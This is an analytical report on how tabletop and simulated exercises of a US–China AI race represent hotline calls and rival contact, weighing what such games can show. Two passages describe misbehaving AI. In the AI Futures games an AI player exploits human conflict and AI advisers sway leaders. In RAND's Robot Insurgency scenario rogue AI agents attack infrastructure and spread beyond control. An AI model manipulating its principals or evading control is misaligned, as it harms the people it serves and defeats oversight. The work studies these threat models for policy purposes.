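# Leader hotlines and direct communication in simulated great-power AI crises

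## What counts as direct contact, and what can an exercise show about it?

A hotline is a standing direct link between the leaders of two governments for use in emergencies. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on the first one between nuclear powers in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. A dozen or so other pairs of governments have since made hotline agreements, as Miller recounts in *Nuclear Hotlines* (2020). More recently, people who study AI policy have begun to run games about another kind of emergency, a race between great powers for advanced AI. Many of these games are tabletop exercises, which are facilitated discussions in which players take roles and decide how to respond to a scenario. In some of them, players can contact the rival leader. No AI crisis has yet brought two great powers to the edge of war, so what players do with that option is some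 of the little evidence we have on how such a conversation might go.

In a hypothetical case, the American president learns from her intelligence officers that a Chinese laboratory is about six weeks from finishing an AI system that they believe could disable most American military networks. Her own laboratories need four months. Some of her advisers want to sabotage the Chinese data centre, others want to drop the safety checks on the American programme to catch up, and one suggests calling the Chinese leader.

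If the American president calls her counterpart, she has to decide how much to disclose of what her officers know. He may tell her that the system is for scientific research, which she cannot verify during the call. He may propose talks, but if they lasted six weeks, he would finish the system in that time. He may also fear an American strike and be willing to give something up to prevent one.

### Four kinds of channel

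A leader hotline carries messages from the one person on each side who can order a strike or call it off. The *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963), which created the Washington–Moscow line, obliged each government to ensure "prompt delivery to its head of government" of the other leader's messages. The line carried text rather than voice, with Moscow writing in Russian and Washington in English. Walker and Facini (2022), in *Atlas of Crisis Communications*, describe its present form as secure email over satellite and fibre-optic cable. According to the Federation of American Scientists' online treaty history, American officials wanted to reserve the link for situations such as military crises that moved too fast for normal consultation.

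That authority has a drawback. Miller points out that a message between leaders bypasses the normal policy process and can temporarily shut most of the government and the military out of the conversation. In the invented case, those shut out might include the people who understand what the Chinese system can do.

A military line connects defence ministries or commanders. Walker and Facini list one between NATO's top commander in Europe and the chief of the Russian General Staff, and another that American and Russian forces set up to keep their operations in Syria from colliding. Officers on such a line can speak quickly and with authority about where their own aircraft are, but they cannot promise that a laboratory will stop training a model.

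An incident channel has a narrower purpose: one government uses it to notify another of a specific kind of accident or event. Officials usually run it, not leaders. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September 2026 to create one for AI, as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In mid-November, it was still unclear from public statements who would staff it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology-policy consultant Paul Triolo expected it to have dedicated technical staff. He said a likely trigger would be an autonomous AI agent getting into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. No such incident has happened in the invented case. Washington is frightened because the Chinese system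 works as its builders intend, and a duty to report accidents would not oblige Beijing to mention it.

Leaders can also use a back channel, an unofficial or secret route such as a trusted envoy. According to Richard Smoke, whom Miller quotes, Kennedy and Khrushchev had to improvise ways to bargain frankly in 1962 because normal diplomacy was too slow and formal. *To the Point of Failure* (2022), a report from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, partly credits informal contacts between senior figures for steadier relations between Washington and Moscow. An envoy can float an offer that neither leader would sign and that both can later deny. This deniability also makes the offer hard to rely on, because the recipient has to work out whether the envoy really speaks for anyone.

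A hotline's name is a poor guide to its type. Walker and Facini record that the hotline between the prime ministers of India and Pakistan runs through the two countries' directors of military operations. They also record that Barack Obama used the US–Russian cyber line, a channel for technical emergencies, to warn Moscow against interfering in the 2016 election. So for any contact, real or simulated, it helps to ask who was actually speaking and what that person could deliver.

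### Three tests for a message

Even if the president sends a message, it may arrive too late, the recipient may not believe it, or it may not change a decision. Each of these failures can occur without the others.

A message counts as having arrived if it reached the decision-maker in time to affect the decision. Diplomatic messages in the Cuban crisis sometimes took many hours, and Miller describes Kennedy's advisers working from contradictory letters and guesses about what Moscow intended. Faster equipment prevents only some failures, because a message also fails to arrive when the line works but nobody is there to answer. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Securing the Signal* (2025) covers both cyber attacks on the channel and refusal to respond.

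To believe a message, the recipient has to accept that it comes from the rival leader and that he means it. Deepfakes (fabricated audio or video of a real person) make the first harder to accept. Game theorists call an unsupported assurance cheap talk because the sender gives up nothing by making it and is not bound by it. Leaders most need a hotline when they least trust each other to want the crisis resolved, but according to an analysis of nuclear risk that Miller quotes, hotlines work only if each side has that trust.

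The effect on decisions is the hardest to establish, and it needs careful interpretation. During the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, for example, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used the hotline to threaten military action unless the fighting stopped within hours. President Lyndon Johnson received the message, took it seriously, and then ordered the US Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast. The message passes all three tests, but Miller judges that the hotline intensified the crisis at that moment. A record that a message had an effect is therefore of little use unless it includes the direction of the effect.

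It is also of little use without some idea of what the leader would have done anyway. Historians can only argue about that, but the people who run a game can, at least in principle, have each team write down its intended move before the message comes in and again afterwards.

### How a game represents a call

The most natural way to simulate direct contact is free negotiation. People play both governments, which makes the exercise two-sided, and the facilitator lets them talk. Whatever they say to each other counts as direct contact. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes Intelligence Rising, an AI race exercise that allows free negotiation between teams playing states and technology firms.

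In a one-sided exercise, such as the Day After exercises from the research organisation RAND, all the players advise one president, so there is no rival team to answer a call. Either the facilitator answers for the rival or the written scenario continues regardless of the call.

In other games, players choose from a menu of moves, which may or may not include contacting the rival leader. Reddie, Booth and colleagues (2023), in *Wargames as Data*, ask whether results from menus are comparable with results from games that allow any response, and they leave the question open. Listing a call reminds players of an option they might never have thought of, and omitting it rules out a call they might have insisted on. The share of teams that "chose to call" therefore means different things in menu and open-response games. The other options on the menu also matter, since a player may call simply because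 they all look like war.

In language-model simulations, AI systems that generate text play the leaders, and direct contact means that one model receives text written by another. Designers can run such a game hundreds of times, which they cannot do with human players such as retired ambassadors, but the results mainly show how the models behave.

### What a scripted rival leaves out

Reddie and colleagues explain why researchers would build a game with no live opponent. They describe a "wargamer's trilemma", a tension between analytical usefulness, realism and player engagement. A rival who behaves identically in every session makes the sessions comparable. Their clearest example is the International Crisis War Game, a three-hour exercise in which experts on nuclear and cyber matters form a national security cabinet. The researchers change one feature of the scenario between groups and compare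 the groups' decisions about nuclear weapons. The drawback is that nothing the players do in the first round alters the second.

In a game like that, the president's team debates, decides to call, and drafts an offer for both sides to pause, with inspectors. The facilitator records the offer, but the second round opens with the same Chinese move that every other team faced, including the teams that chose sabotage. The exercise provides a useful record of the team's wish to call and the reasons for it, but it can't show whether the call would have worked, because there was no one on the other end to persuade.

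Having a facilitator improvise the Chinese leader's answer does not solve this. The call succeeds if he plays the leader as frightened and open to a deal, and fails if he plays him as confident. The outcome therefore reflects the facilitator's opinion of Beijing, which may be well informed.

A scripted rival works well for sending the same message to many teams. The researchers Benjamin Jensen and Brandon Valeriano gave more than 250 participants one of four briefing packets, which varied whether the crisis began with a cyber attack and whether the players had a cyber response available. The same design could send a reassuring message from the rival leader to half the teams and no message to the rest. That would measure whether recipients believe the message and how it affects their decisions. It would not show whether a real rival would have sent such a message or kept to it.

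In two-sided games, a live player answers the call, but this distorts the result in a different way. The person playing the Chinese leader often acts on preconceptions about him. Reddie and colleagues note that players in Island Intercept, a game about a crisis between the United States and China over Taiwan, may caricature both governments. In another of their games, SIGNAL, the countries did not have real names, but players still treated the large one at the top of the map as Russia. If the person playing the Chinese leader thinks that Chinese leaders never make concessions, the call will fail because of that belief.

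### How much weight the results can bear

The most obvious problem is having too few sessions. Suppose the president's crisis is run ten times, five with a hotline and five without, and war breaks out in two of the sessions with a hotline and four of those without. The difference could be due to chance. If six of the ten groups were going to end in war whatever the arrangements, random assignment would put two or fewer of those six on the hotline side about 26 per cent of the time. With forty sessions and the same proportions, the figure falls to about 1 per cent. But forty sessions with senior players take years to arrange, and Reddie and colleagues add that the more options a game offers, the more sessions it needs.

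An exercise that always has a hotline, or never has one, can't compare outcomes with and without it. A calm ending after a call proves little without matched sessions that differ only in whether a hotline is available, because the teams that call may be those that were already looking for a compromise.

Players also know that they are in a game. Reddie and colleagues argue that consequences inside a game matter only as far as players are invested in the outcome, and that bored players may decide at random. A real president who telephones a rival risks looking weak at home and alarming her allies, but a player risks little, so games probably overstate how readily leaders would call. They may also overstate trust when colleagues play the two governments. No one knows how large these errors are.

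Compressed time most weakens an exercise's ability to test whether a message would arrive. A game may cover months in an afternoon, while a message crosses the room in seconds. Nobody has to translate it, wake the recipient, or check that the voice is genuine. Unless the designers build in delay and interference, delivery is guaranteed, and the exercise tests only what happens afterward, starting with whether the recipient believes the message.

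In a free-form game, the facilitator decides what happens. If the two sides agree on inspections and one of them cheats, the facilitator rules on whether the inspectors notice. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report the experience of three facilitators who helped design the game, ran it and then co-wrote the paper. The three acknowledge that they may have pushed the stories in particular directions.

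People who run wargames usually reply that critics ask for the wrong thing, because a game reveals options and reasoning rather than probabilities. Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarise a typology by the wargaming scholar Bartels that fits this view. Some games are meant to draw out experts' mental models of a problem, and others are meant to find options that nobody had considered. By that standard, a single session can be useful if, for instance, a team works out how to prove that it has paused its programme.

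The reply is fair, but it does not cover every claim people draw from games. Bartels's typology also includes games that compare decisions under different conditions, and Reddie and colleagues want wargames to produce data for such comparisons. Claims about effects drawn from these games have to meet the usual standards for sample size and controls. So does a facilitator's claim that players "usually" distrusted an offer, since "usually" is a statement about frequency.

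The reasons players give for their choices about direct contact are a better guide to real crises than how often they make each choice, but some reasons apply only to the game. "We only have twenty minutes left" reflects the exercise's time limit, while a real president could also think, "He will keep us talking until the system is finished."

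## What happens when rival teams in an AI exercise can talk to each other?

Each turn of Intelligence Rising includes a negotiation phase, in which the team playing the American government can make an offer to the team playing the Chinese government. The game normally has four teams, two playing governments and two playing technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) describes an early design in which eight players had named roles, including an American president and a secretary of defense. Teams in later games usually had two or three people. A conversation between the two government teams is the game's closest equivalent to a call between leaders, although the person who starts it may not be playing the leader.

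### How a turn works

After negotiating, each team chooses up to two "policy actions" and decides how to divide its AI research effort. A policy action can be almost anything the players can describe, such as a treaty or a cyber operation. The teams commit without knowing what the others have chosen, and the facilitator then resolves everything at once, using dice rolls and each team's scores for budget, soft power (influence), hard power (military strength) and cyber power.

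A team can also keep its policy actions or research secret, and the facilitator then resolves them privately. This makes promises from the negotiation phase hard to check. At best, the other side finds out at the end of the turn whether a promise was kept, and it may not find out even then if the promise was broken in secret. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that players in most games behaved deceptively in private while criticising the same conduct in public. In their example, a Microsoft team signs a treaty against advancing AI capabilities before the safety research is complete, then keeps advancing them in secret.

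Research moves the teams towards what the designers call radically transformative AI, meaning systems that would change society about as much as farming or the steam engine did. A team that reaches this level rolls dice to find out whether its system is safe. If several teams get there and any one of them rolls badly, the story ends badly for everyone, which gives the players a shared reason to make a deal. But each team has its own conditions for winning, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe the game as implicitly zero-sum, so the players also have reasons to cheat on any deal they make.

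When the two governments sign a treaty on AI, the facilitator has the option of asking each one in secret whether it will comply or try to break the agreement. He also tells them how easy it would be to break, which depends on how much effort they put into verification. The facilitator can therefore learn whether each side meant to keep its word when the treaty took effect, which no real government learns about its rival.

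### Where the findings come from

The published findings cover 43 games, almost 200 hours of play, run between September 2020 and July 2024 by the three facilitators who helped design the game. After each game, the organisers encouraged the facilitator to fill in a form describing the main events and rating the prominence of eleven themes, including military threats and agreements between states or companies. Facilitators completed the form for 17 games (40 per cent) and wrote a report for the client for about a quarter of all games.

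To prepare the study, a colleague who had not run any of the games gave each of the three facilitators his own old forms to reread. Each facilitator then wrote down his answers to three broad questions, one of which was about recurring storylines and player behaviour. The three then sorted the answers into clusters together. Writing separately at first somewhat reduced the influence of one facilitator's memory on the others', but they had been exchanging lessons from their games for years, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that the reflections are not independent.

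The study gives counts for few of the patterns it describes. It reports that negotiations "usually" fail and defections are "common", but does not give the number of games for either. The forms asked about agreements directly, and even a tally from 17 games would show whether "usually" meant nine games or fifteen.

The players were also an unusual group. Five of the games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to know and worry about AI risk. Most of the rest were for existing groups such as university courses, think tanks, AI companies and training programmes. At least 39 of the 43 games included an AI expert. Of the 35 games with a physical location, 21 were in the United Kingdom, 7 were in the United States and none were in China. The people playing Beijing may have known a lot about machine learning but little about how a Chinese leader would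 receive an American offer.

### Late talks and broken agreements

Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe some games in which the American and Chinese governments largely leave AI to the companies, which tends to favour the American firms. This sometimes provokes a violent response from China, especially when two American firms are racing each other and neglecting safety. In other games the governments are closely involved, and the race often leads to negotiations near the end. The facilitators saw these late negotiations more often when, in their own judgement, players portrayed the American and Chinese leaders realistically.

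Such talks usually failed to produce an arrangement that satisfied both states, which the facilitators link to time pressure. When teams did hurriedly draft an arrangement, one or more teams often defected, and cyber or military conflict followed in the last minutes of the game.

The talks may have come so late because both governments spent much of their early negotiating time on their own side. American government players typically used the early turns to persuade American companies to join forces or agree on a strategy. The Chinese government and company players often sat at the same table and planned their moves together, although the facilitator had presented them as separate teams and nobody had told them to work together. Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that technology firms spent a fair amount of time trying to convince both governments, including the rival one, that AI safety mattered.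 Such a company could serve as a back channel between the governments, though the facilitators do not report whether any government used one that way.

A sudden shift in the race late in the game could also bring the two blocs together. For instance, one side might steal the leader's research in a cyber attack on the final turn and draw level. This sometimes led to negotiations, but it could also lead to further attacks. In some games nobody reacted, and both sides went ahead and rolled the dice on their systems. Rivals in these games often made contact in response to an emergency that had already changed what each side could gain by waiting.

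The runner-up could also attack, and in "quite a few" games it did so to stop the leader from finishing. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that the game's developers have grown more concerned about governments turning to military action for this purpose. The two sides have only a few minutes in which to call or attack, and for the runner-up, an attack has the advantage of not depending on the other side's honesty.

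The finding about defection needs careful reading because it rests on so few games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or jointly develop the most advanced AI, and that those games usually had at least one defection. If there were five such games and somebody defected in four, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the underlying defection rate would run from about 28 to 99 per cent, even if the games were a fair sample. Those results would be consistent with most such agreements holding.

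"At least one defection" also becomes more likely as more parties sign a treaty. If four teams sign and each independently has a 20 per cent chance of breaking the treaty, at least one will break it in 59 per cent of games. Most such treaties would therefore suffer a defection, even though each team usually keeps its word. This still matters in a race to build dangerous technology, where one cheat may be enough to cause disaster. But it is weak evidence that the Chinese and American leaders were lying to each other when they talked.

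The defector was usually a team with substantial AI research resources. Companies start this game with a research advantage over governments, so in some cases the defector may have been a company whose government meant to comply. Players on American company teams acted without their government's knowledge much more often than players on Chinese company teams. A US president could therefore make an honest promise over a hotline and still fail to deliver it because an American AI company acted against it.

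The secret check may raise the number of defections, because a facilitator who privately asks every signatory whether it would like to cheat suggests the idea to players who might not have thought of it. The timing also encourages cheating. A team that breaks a treaty on the final turn faces little retaliation because the game is about to end, whereas a real leader would have to live with the consequences.

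For these reasons, players in the game probably break deals straight after making them more often than real governments would. But a real government would have far better ways to hide a violation than a player sending a private message to the facilitator, and much more to gain if it succeeded. It isn't obvious which of these differences matters more.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues think the best chances came when players recognised the scale of the problem early, built trust over years of game time, and eventually made agreements with rigorous verification. This is plausible and fits what they report about rushed deals, but it follows partly from the rules. The more effort the parties put into verification, the harder the facilitator makes it to defect, so the game will tend to reward verification whether or not inspectors would find anything in a real data centre.

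Even when nobody tried to violate a treaty, the facilitator would typically call for a dice roll to decide the ending, to represent the difficulty of governing the technology and making it safe. A bad outcome after an agreement therefore does not always mean that the two governments failed to communicate.

### One game as its players remembered it

Facilitators' summaries seldom include what the teams said to each other. For one online game, however, several players published their recollections alongside a summary by the facilitator, who was one of the study's three facilitators. This is a single case and may be one of the study's 43 games, so it adds detail but should not count as separate support for the study's findings.

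Two people played the United States, and one person each played China, Tencent and Alphabet. The American team wanted an agreement from early on. Over six years of game time, by the facilitator's estimate, the teams worked out a treaty under which the United States would police Alphabet, China would police Tencent, and everyone would share safety research. They called it the Singapore Agreement, after the voice channel where they negotiated most of it. The treaty had no arbiter, and companies run by the facilitator did not sign it and kept improving their systems.

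During the talks, American and Chinese ships clashed near Taiwan. The person playing China said that each side sank a vessel and that there would be no AI negotiations that round. He then announced that China would stand down. The facilitator said the conflict eased before it became a wider war because the AI agreement could not move forward without peace. This is the clearest example in these accounts of diplomatic contact calming a crisis. It worked because both sides were negotiating something they did not want to lose.

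The Chinese player later wrote that he also used these negotiations to keep the Americans from looking too closely at China, which had been secretly building up cyber power since the first turn. At one tense moment he posted a revised draft of the treaty that left out a line in which China gave up some cyber power and promised not to hack. The American player, who had to sign before the round ended, did not notice. The Chinese player did not claim to have foreseen this, but the omission meant that nobody could later accuse China of breaking that promise.

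The treaty collapsed when China came close to an unbeatable lead in cyber power. The American team told Alphabet that it would ignore any research the company did on cyber weapons, which the treaty forbade. Alphabet's player went further and openly researched the capability that would lead to artificial general intelligence, or AI able to do most of what people can do. By then, the American team had used both of its actions for the turn. One of its players remembered having about two minutes to respond and spending them in despair.

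None of the accounts mentions a message from the American team to the Chinese one in those two minutes. The players could still talk, and the Americans could easily have promised to halt Alphabet. China might not have believed them, since they had just helped to break the treaty that they had proposed. China attacked Alphabet's headquarters and servers. Its player had already spoken privately with the facilitator, who told him that other countries would condone the use of force.

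After the attack, the American team offered to join a coalition led by China. The offer failed because the facilitator ruled, after a dice roll at poor odds, that Congress could not pass the necessary bill. By his account, the American president then retaliated with nuclear weapons, and China won the game.

This game showed that a message can do harm when the other side believes it. The Americans trusted the Chinese player's friendly conduct for most of the game. He had counted on this because he expected his fellow players, who came from an AI safety programme, to be kind and to want the story to end well. A different group might have asked for proof much sooner. It might also have failed to reach any agreement, leaving nothing to restrain the clash near Taiwan.

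Alphabet's player was shocked by the speed and violence of China's response. Other companies had been advancing AI throughout the game without punishment from either government, and he seems to have inferred that his own move would bring at most a protest. A clear warning from Beijing about what it would treat as grounds for an attack might have changed his decision. The teams had a channel open for years but, as far as their accounts show, did not use it to clarify those grounds.

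### What changes when one side starts out wanting a deal

The AI Futures exercises begin much closer to the crisis. The *AI 2027* team, whose forecast has AI systems overtaking human abilities by the end of 2027, developed these tabletop games to explore how events might go differently. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes a game with about a dozen players, including people playing an American president and his chief of staff. One person represented the whole AI safety community. Adler played the AI, and dice determined its values.

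Each 30-minute round covered a few months. In a round that covers three months, a ten-minute conversation between the two leaders uses up a month of simulated time. The leaders have almost no time to work out terms, consult experts or arrange inspections, so agreement is harder than it would be over three real months.

A participant in two AI Futures games has described the outcomes when different governments wanted to slow down AI development. In the first game, the scenario gave the United States a president who was far more worried about AI, and far more competent, than the participant expected of a real administration. The United States led an international effort to pause AI development for as long as possible. China made a counterproposal but could not get support even from economic partners such as Brazil, whose players were afraid to oppose the United States. The pause went ahead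 and the humans won easily.

In the second game, China was the cautious and competent government. It considered both human extinction and American dominance of AI unacceptable, while the other players acted roughly as the participants expected their real counterparts to. This time the AIs won easily. China could lead on safety and put all its resources into catching up in computing power, but it had little to offer an American government and a leading American laboratory that did not much care about the risk.

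The participant attributed the difference to what each side could expect without a deal. In the first game, if talks broke down, the United States would probably win the race and accept some risk of losing control of its AI, so China had reason to take almost any deal that gave it a share of the future. In the second game, the United States was still likely to win without a deal, and it was not worried enough about the danger to give anything up. On this account, even a message from China that Washington fully believed would not have given the United States a reason to stop.

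The explanation is persuasive, but two games can't establish it. Under the scenario, Washington wanted a pause in the first game and Beijing wanted one in the second, so neither game shows when a government would come to want one by itself. The participant doesn't say when China made particular offers, or describe a call between the two leaders. A second person involved thought China had been too timid and should have pressed for a deal earlier and harder. That might have been difficult, since the second scenario began only about nine months before superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) arrived.

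Conflict among the humans also helped the AI player, who used it to advance the AIs' goals. The participant thought that once AI passed a certain level of capability, everyone of strategic importance would need AI advisers. If both leaders rely on AI systems to interpret messages and draft replies, and those systems benefit from conflict, they may influence the exchange even when the hotline works, a problem older hotlines never had. The participant was unsure whether real AI systems would be as persuasive as the ones in the game.

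### Exercises with a Chinese team but no recorded call

RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) introduces Breakwater, a game that examines when competitors in an AI race might use cyber attacks or military force to slow each other down. A call between rivals would be meant to prevent such attacks. The researchers also want to know how beliefs about the pace of AI affect the willingness to take risks, and what makes the competition more stable. RAND does not say in its summary whether rival players can talk to each other.

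Whether rival teams can talk to each other would change the meaning of any attack in the game. If players can talk but strike anyway, the reasons they give for not calling, or for ignoring the answer, would be some of the most useful evidence on this subject. RAND describes its findings so far as initial observations and hypotheses from early plays, which suggests that nobody should treat them as settled in either case.

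RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes an earlier game from the same research centre that covers a longer period. The game is about how national leaders handle the development of artificial general intelligence and its spread through their societies. RAND's summary of this game also does not mention direct contact between leaders.

The Institute for Security and Technology ran a crisis exercise in Washington on 8 April 2025. Participants played American bodies such as the CIA and the State Department, as well as foreign actors including China. According to the institute's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025), the scenario began with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI laboratory. Signs of foreign interference followed, and then the possibility that China had achieved artificial general intelligence.

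In a situation like this, a president might want to ask the Chinese leader what was going on. The teams discussed how to verify the intelligence and what response would be proportionate, but the Institute does not report whether anyone asked the people playing China, or whether the rules allowed it. One attendee, Peter Huang, said there was "no plan, no manual" for such events. If American officials have no plan for their own response, they are unlikely to have agreed on what a leader should ask in the first call, though this is an inference about the real world that the exercise did not measure.

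In a half-day simulation at Georgia Tech the same spring, one player's move alarmed the others. According to Georgia Tech's *Faculty, Students Pilot AI Crisis Simulation* (2025), participants received a report that pathogens made with the help of AI were spreading across Central Asia. The player representing China quickly closed the borders and brought back pandemic lockdowns, causing global confusion and economic instability. Parv Mahajan, who directed the simulation, said he could not have predicted it.

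The other participants were there to debate and coordinate their responses, so the player presumably had a chance to explain. Georgia Tech does not say whether he warned anyone beforehand. A foreign government watching China seal itself off might wonder whether Beijing was containing an outbreak or preparing for a war, and a short message could help it tell which. Other governments would have to take much less on trust than with a promise to stop an AI programme, because they could soon compare the message with what Chinese hospitals and border posts were doing.

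### Did contact fail, or did it come too late?

The failed endgame talks in Intelligence Rising are the strongest evidence that contact came too late. Players who had spent hours racing tried to settle control of a world-changing technology in a few minutes, while secret research continued and the game neared its end. Few could be expected to succeed under those conditions, so their failure is little evidence of what the same teams could have done with a channel and a draft agreement ready from the second turn.

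Yet starting early was not enough in the online game. The teams talked for years of game time, but the agreement collapsed because China was secretly gaining power, the United States decided to cheat in response, and Alphabet exceeded even what Washington had allowed. Starting sooner would have given China's player longer to exploit the talks. The American team lacked a way to see the cyber build-up and firm control over its own company.

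The facilitators' preference for early trust-building does not settle the question either, because teams that start talking on the first turn may already be more cooperative. None of the exercises described here randomly assigned groups to open negotiations early or late while giving them the same total time to talk.

Most of the contact in these games was about negotiating a treaty rather than stopping an attack that might be hours away. Players wanted the rival to give up the lead, accept inspections or share control of the most powerful technology in the story. A leader might reasonably refuse all of that and still agree to hold his missiles for a day. In the published recollections, the two governments backed away from a military clash only once, when their navies were near Taiwan, and China's player had only to announce that his ships would stand down. No one in that game tried a similarly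 modest step after Alphabet's breakthrough, when it might have given the Americans time to stop their own company.

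## Do teams advising a president choose to contact the other side?

In RAND's Day After exercises, ten to sixteen people act as the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises an American president in an emergency. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and runs the meeting, and nobody plays China. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the format, which takes two hours and has two turns. In the first turn, an expert briefs the committee on a crisis, and the members discuss their goals and weigh courses of action that their staffs have supposedly prepared. In the second, the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and they advise the president again. The scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present.

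No one plays the president either, so the committee can recommend a call but can't make one. The exercise can show whether advisers think of calling, but not what a call would achieve. Intelligence Rising is less useful for testing this, because its negotiation phase reminds players every turn that they can talk.

RAND did not set out to test communication, though, and its method does not track what happens to a proposal during the meeting. Notetakers record the discussion, and analysts then identify the judgements on which the advice depended, the capabilities players wished they had, and the plans ("playbooks") they wished someone had already written. If a player said the president should call Beijing, the findings might therefore record only that the player wanted a better channel, and not whether the rest of the committee agreed.

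### Two Moonshots: a Chinese crash programme

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of the scenario. In it, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching artificial general intelligence within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company claims that its own system has already reached artificial general intelligence and asks the government for support.

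Much of the advice concerned domestic policy. Players often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation, and looked for ways to give AI laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data. They also wanted the government to be able to judge whether the Chinese timetable and the American company's claim were technically plausible.

On China, the players' advice depended on what they feared most. Those who worried more about falling behind wanted to counter Chinese progress or speed up American progress. Those who worried more about the technology's safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach what Predd and colleagues call an "entente with China", an understanding between the two governments. Similarly, a deal in the AI Futures games depended on how dangerous the stronger government thought AI was.

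Reaching an entente would require talking to Beijing, so at least some players wanted contact in a broad sense. RAND's summary does not mention who would approach Beijing, through what channel, or how many players or groups favoured doing so. It also does not mention a call to the Chinese leader, but that does not mean players considered one and rejected it.

How Washington found out about the Chinese programme could also affect whether advisers suggest a call. In RAND's summary, the news comes from American intelligence agencies, but Girven, who described the exercise series for RAND, writes that China announces the programme. If Beijing has announced it, the president can ask the Chinese leader about it. If only an intelligence source has revealed it, asking would reveal the source's existence to him, so her advisers would have a reason to advise against a call whether or not they trust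 him.

### Cyber Surprise: a sudden Chinese advantage

In this scenario, American intelligence discovers that China has built LING MAO, an AI system that finds and repairs weaknesses in software. As China starts using it, the United States begins to lose its long-standing secret access to Chinese networks. Over the following week, cyberattacks hit American banks, factories and telecommunications companies, and cripple systems in Taiwan just before a typhoon. The evidence suggests that Beijing is responsible but does not prove it.

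According to *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a newsletter article on RAND's findings, players in the six sessions were strikingly willing to escalate. Many wanted to sabotage LING MAO or use the remaining access to Chinese networks before it disappeared. Others raised the possibility of stealing the model. Several described the situation as "use-it-or-lose-it" because they feared a lasting shift in the balance of power.

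The article does not mention any proposal to contact Beijing, but it is a brief account of a longer report, so the omission is very weak evidence about what the players discussed. Their reasoning helps explain why a call might have been unattractive. A president who complained about LING MAO would confirm that American spies were watching it, and the Chinese operators might then look harder for any access the Americans still had. Players who valued that access would want to use it before talking to Beijing, if they talked at all.

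The players also had a good reason to call, because they could not tell whether the Chinese state had launched the attacks, an AI system had escaped its operators' control, or a third party was exploiting the confusion. If a system had escaped, the Chinese government might have been as alarmed as the American one, and would have known far more about how to stop the system. Attacking LING MAO at that point could have hit the people trying to regain control.

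### Robot Insurgency: an attack by nobody's government

RAND's third scenario gives the clearest evidence on whether teams choose to contact the other side. It begins with a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. The attack kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and there are reports of similar attacks around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible until a week later in the scenario, when the committee learns that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and are taking over factories, and their goals are unknown.

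RAND ran this scenario four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. The players' first-turn advice depended on whom they suspected:

- If China had launched the attack, players considered it an act of war. They thought the United States should respond assertively and act to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait.
- If terrorists had launched it, players thought that the United States might need a broad international coalition, preferably one that included China.
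- If a rogue AI had launched it, players wanted rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks and stop the agents from spreading.

Players regarded these responses as mutually exclusive. As Smith and colleagues explain, the United States would struggle to mobilise quickly against China around Taiwan while also seeking deep collaboration with it. A wrong guess in the first turn could therefore be very damaging. If the committee blames China and sends warships towards Taiwan, it may learn a week later that an AI was responsible and that it needs Chinese engineers to shut down infected data centres. By then Beijing may have put its own forces on alert and cut its networks off from American investigators, and recalling the ships would not make up the lost time.

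This is an inference from the structure of the scenario. Smith and colleagues do not report which response each group recommended in the first turn, or whether any group had to reverse itself.

Once players in all four exercises knew that the attacker was a rogue AI, they said that international cooperation, including with China, would be vital. They thought it would help to set up what RAND calls a back channel to Beijing before such a crisis, so that the two sides could become familiar with the threat and later coordinate a response. RAND does not specify who would use it, but sharing technical details about runaway software seems better suited to the specialist officials of an incident channel than to a secret envoy.

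Players in all four exercises also wanted plans for quick international cooperation, since diplomatic arrangements would be hard to set up in time. In one exercise, players pointed out that the AI had probably compromised much of the world's telecommunications network, so they would need a separate, trusted means of communication. Without one, neither leader could be sure that a call was genuine or that the AI was not listening. Some players also wanted to talk to the attacking AI, but it did not communicate with them, and they felt they needed to understand its motives before they could try.

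All four groups wanted a channel, and their agreement is more impressive because the groups were so different. According to RAND's count of participants, one group consisted entirely of 11 current or former government officials, while another had only one official among 12 people. But four groups is a small sample, and even if they had been chosen at random, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of such groups that would want a channel would run from about 40 to 100 per cent.

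RAND also made cooperation unusually easy to support by telling players for certain that no government was behind the attack, which real officials might spend months arguing about. It is also easier to say that a back channel would have been useful than to advise the president to call Xi that afternoon. RAND reports that players in every exercise wanted the channel, but not how many groups advised contacting the other side immediately through existing lines.

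### Does attribution have to come before contact?

The players mostly treated attribution, or establishing who carried out an attack, as something to finish before choosing how to deal with China. Several in each exercise wanted the government to invest in doing it faster. The president could also use contact with China to help with attribution. In Robot Insurgency, there are reports of similar attacks around the world, so an obvious first question for the president to ask is whether China has been hit too.

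Smith and colleagues list some "no-regret" measures that players considered worth taking whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. The list does not include calling Beijing, although asking whether China had suffered the same attack would make some sense under every explanation the players considered.

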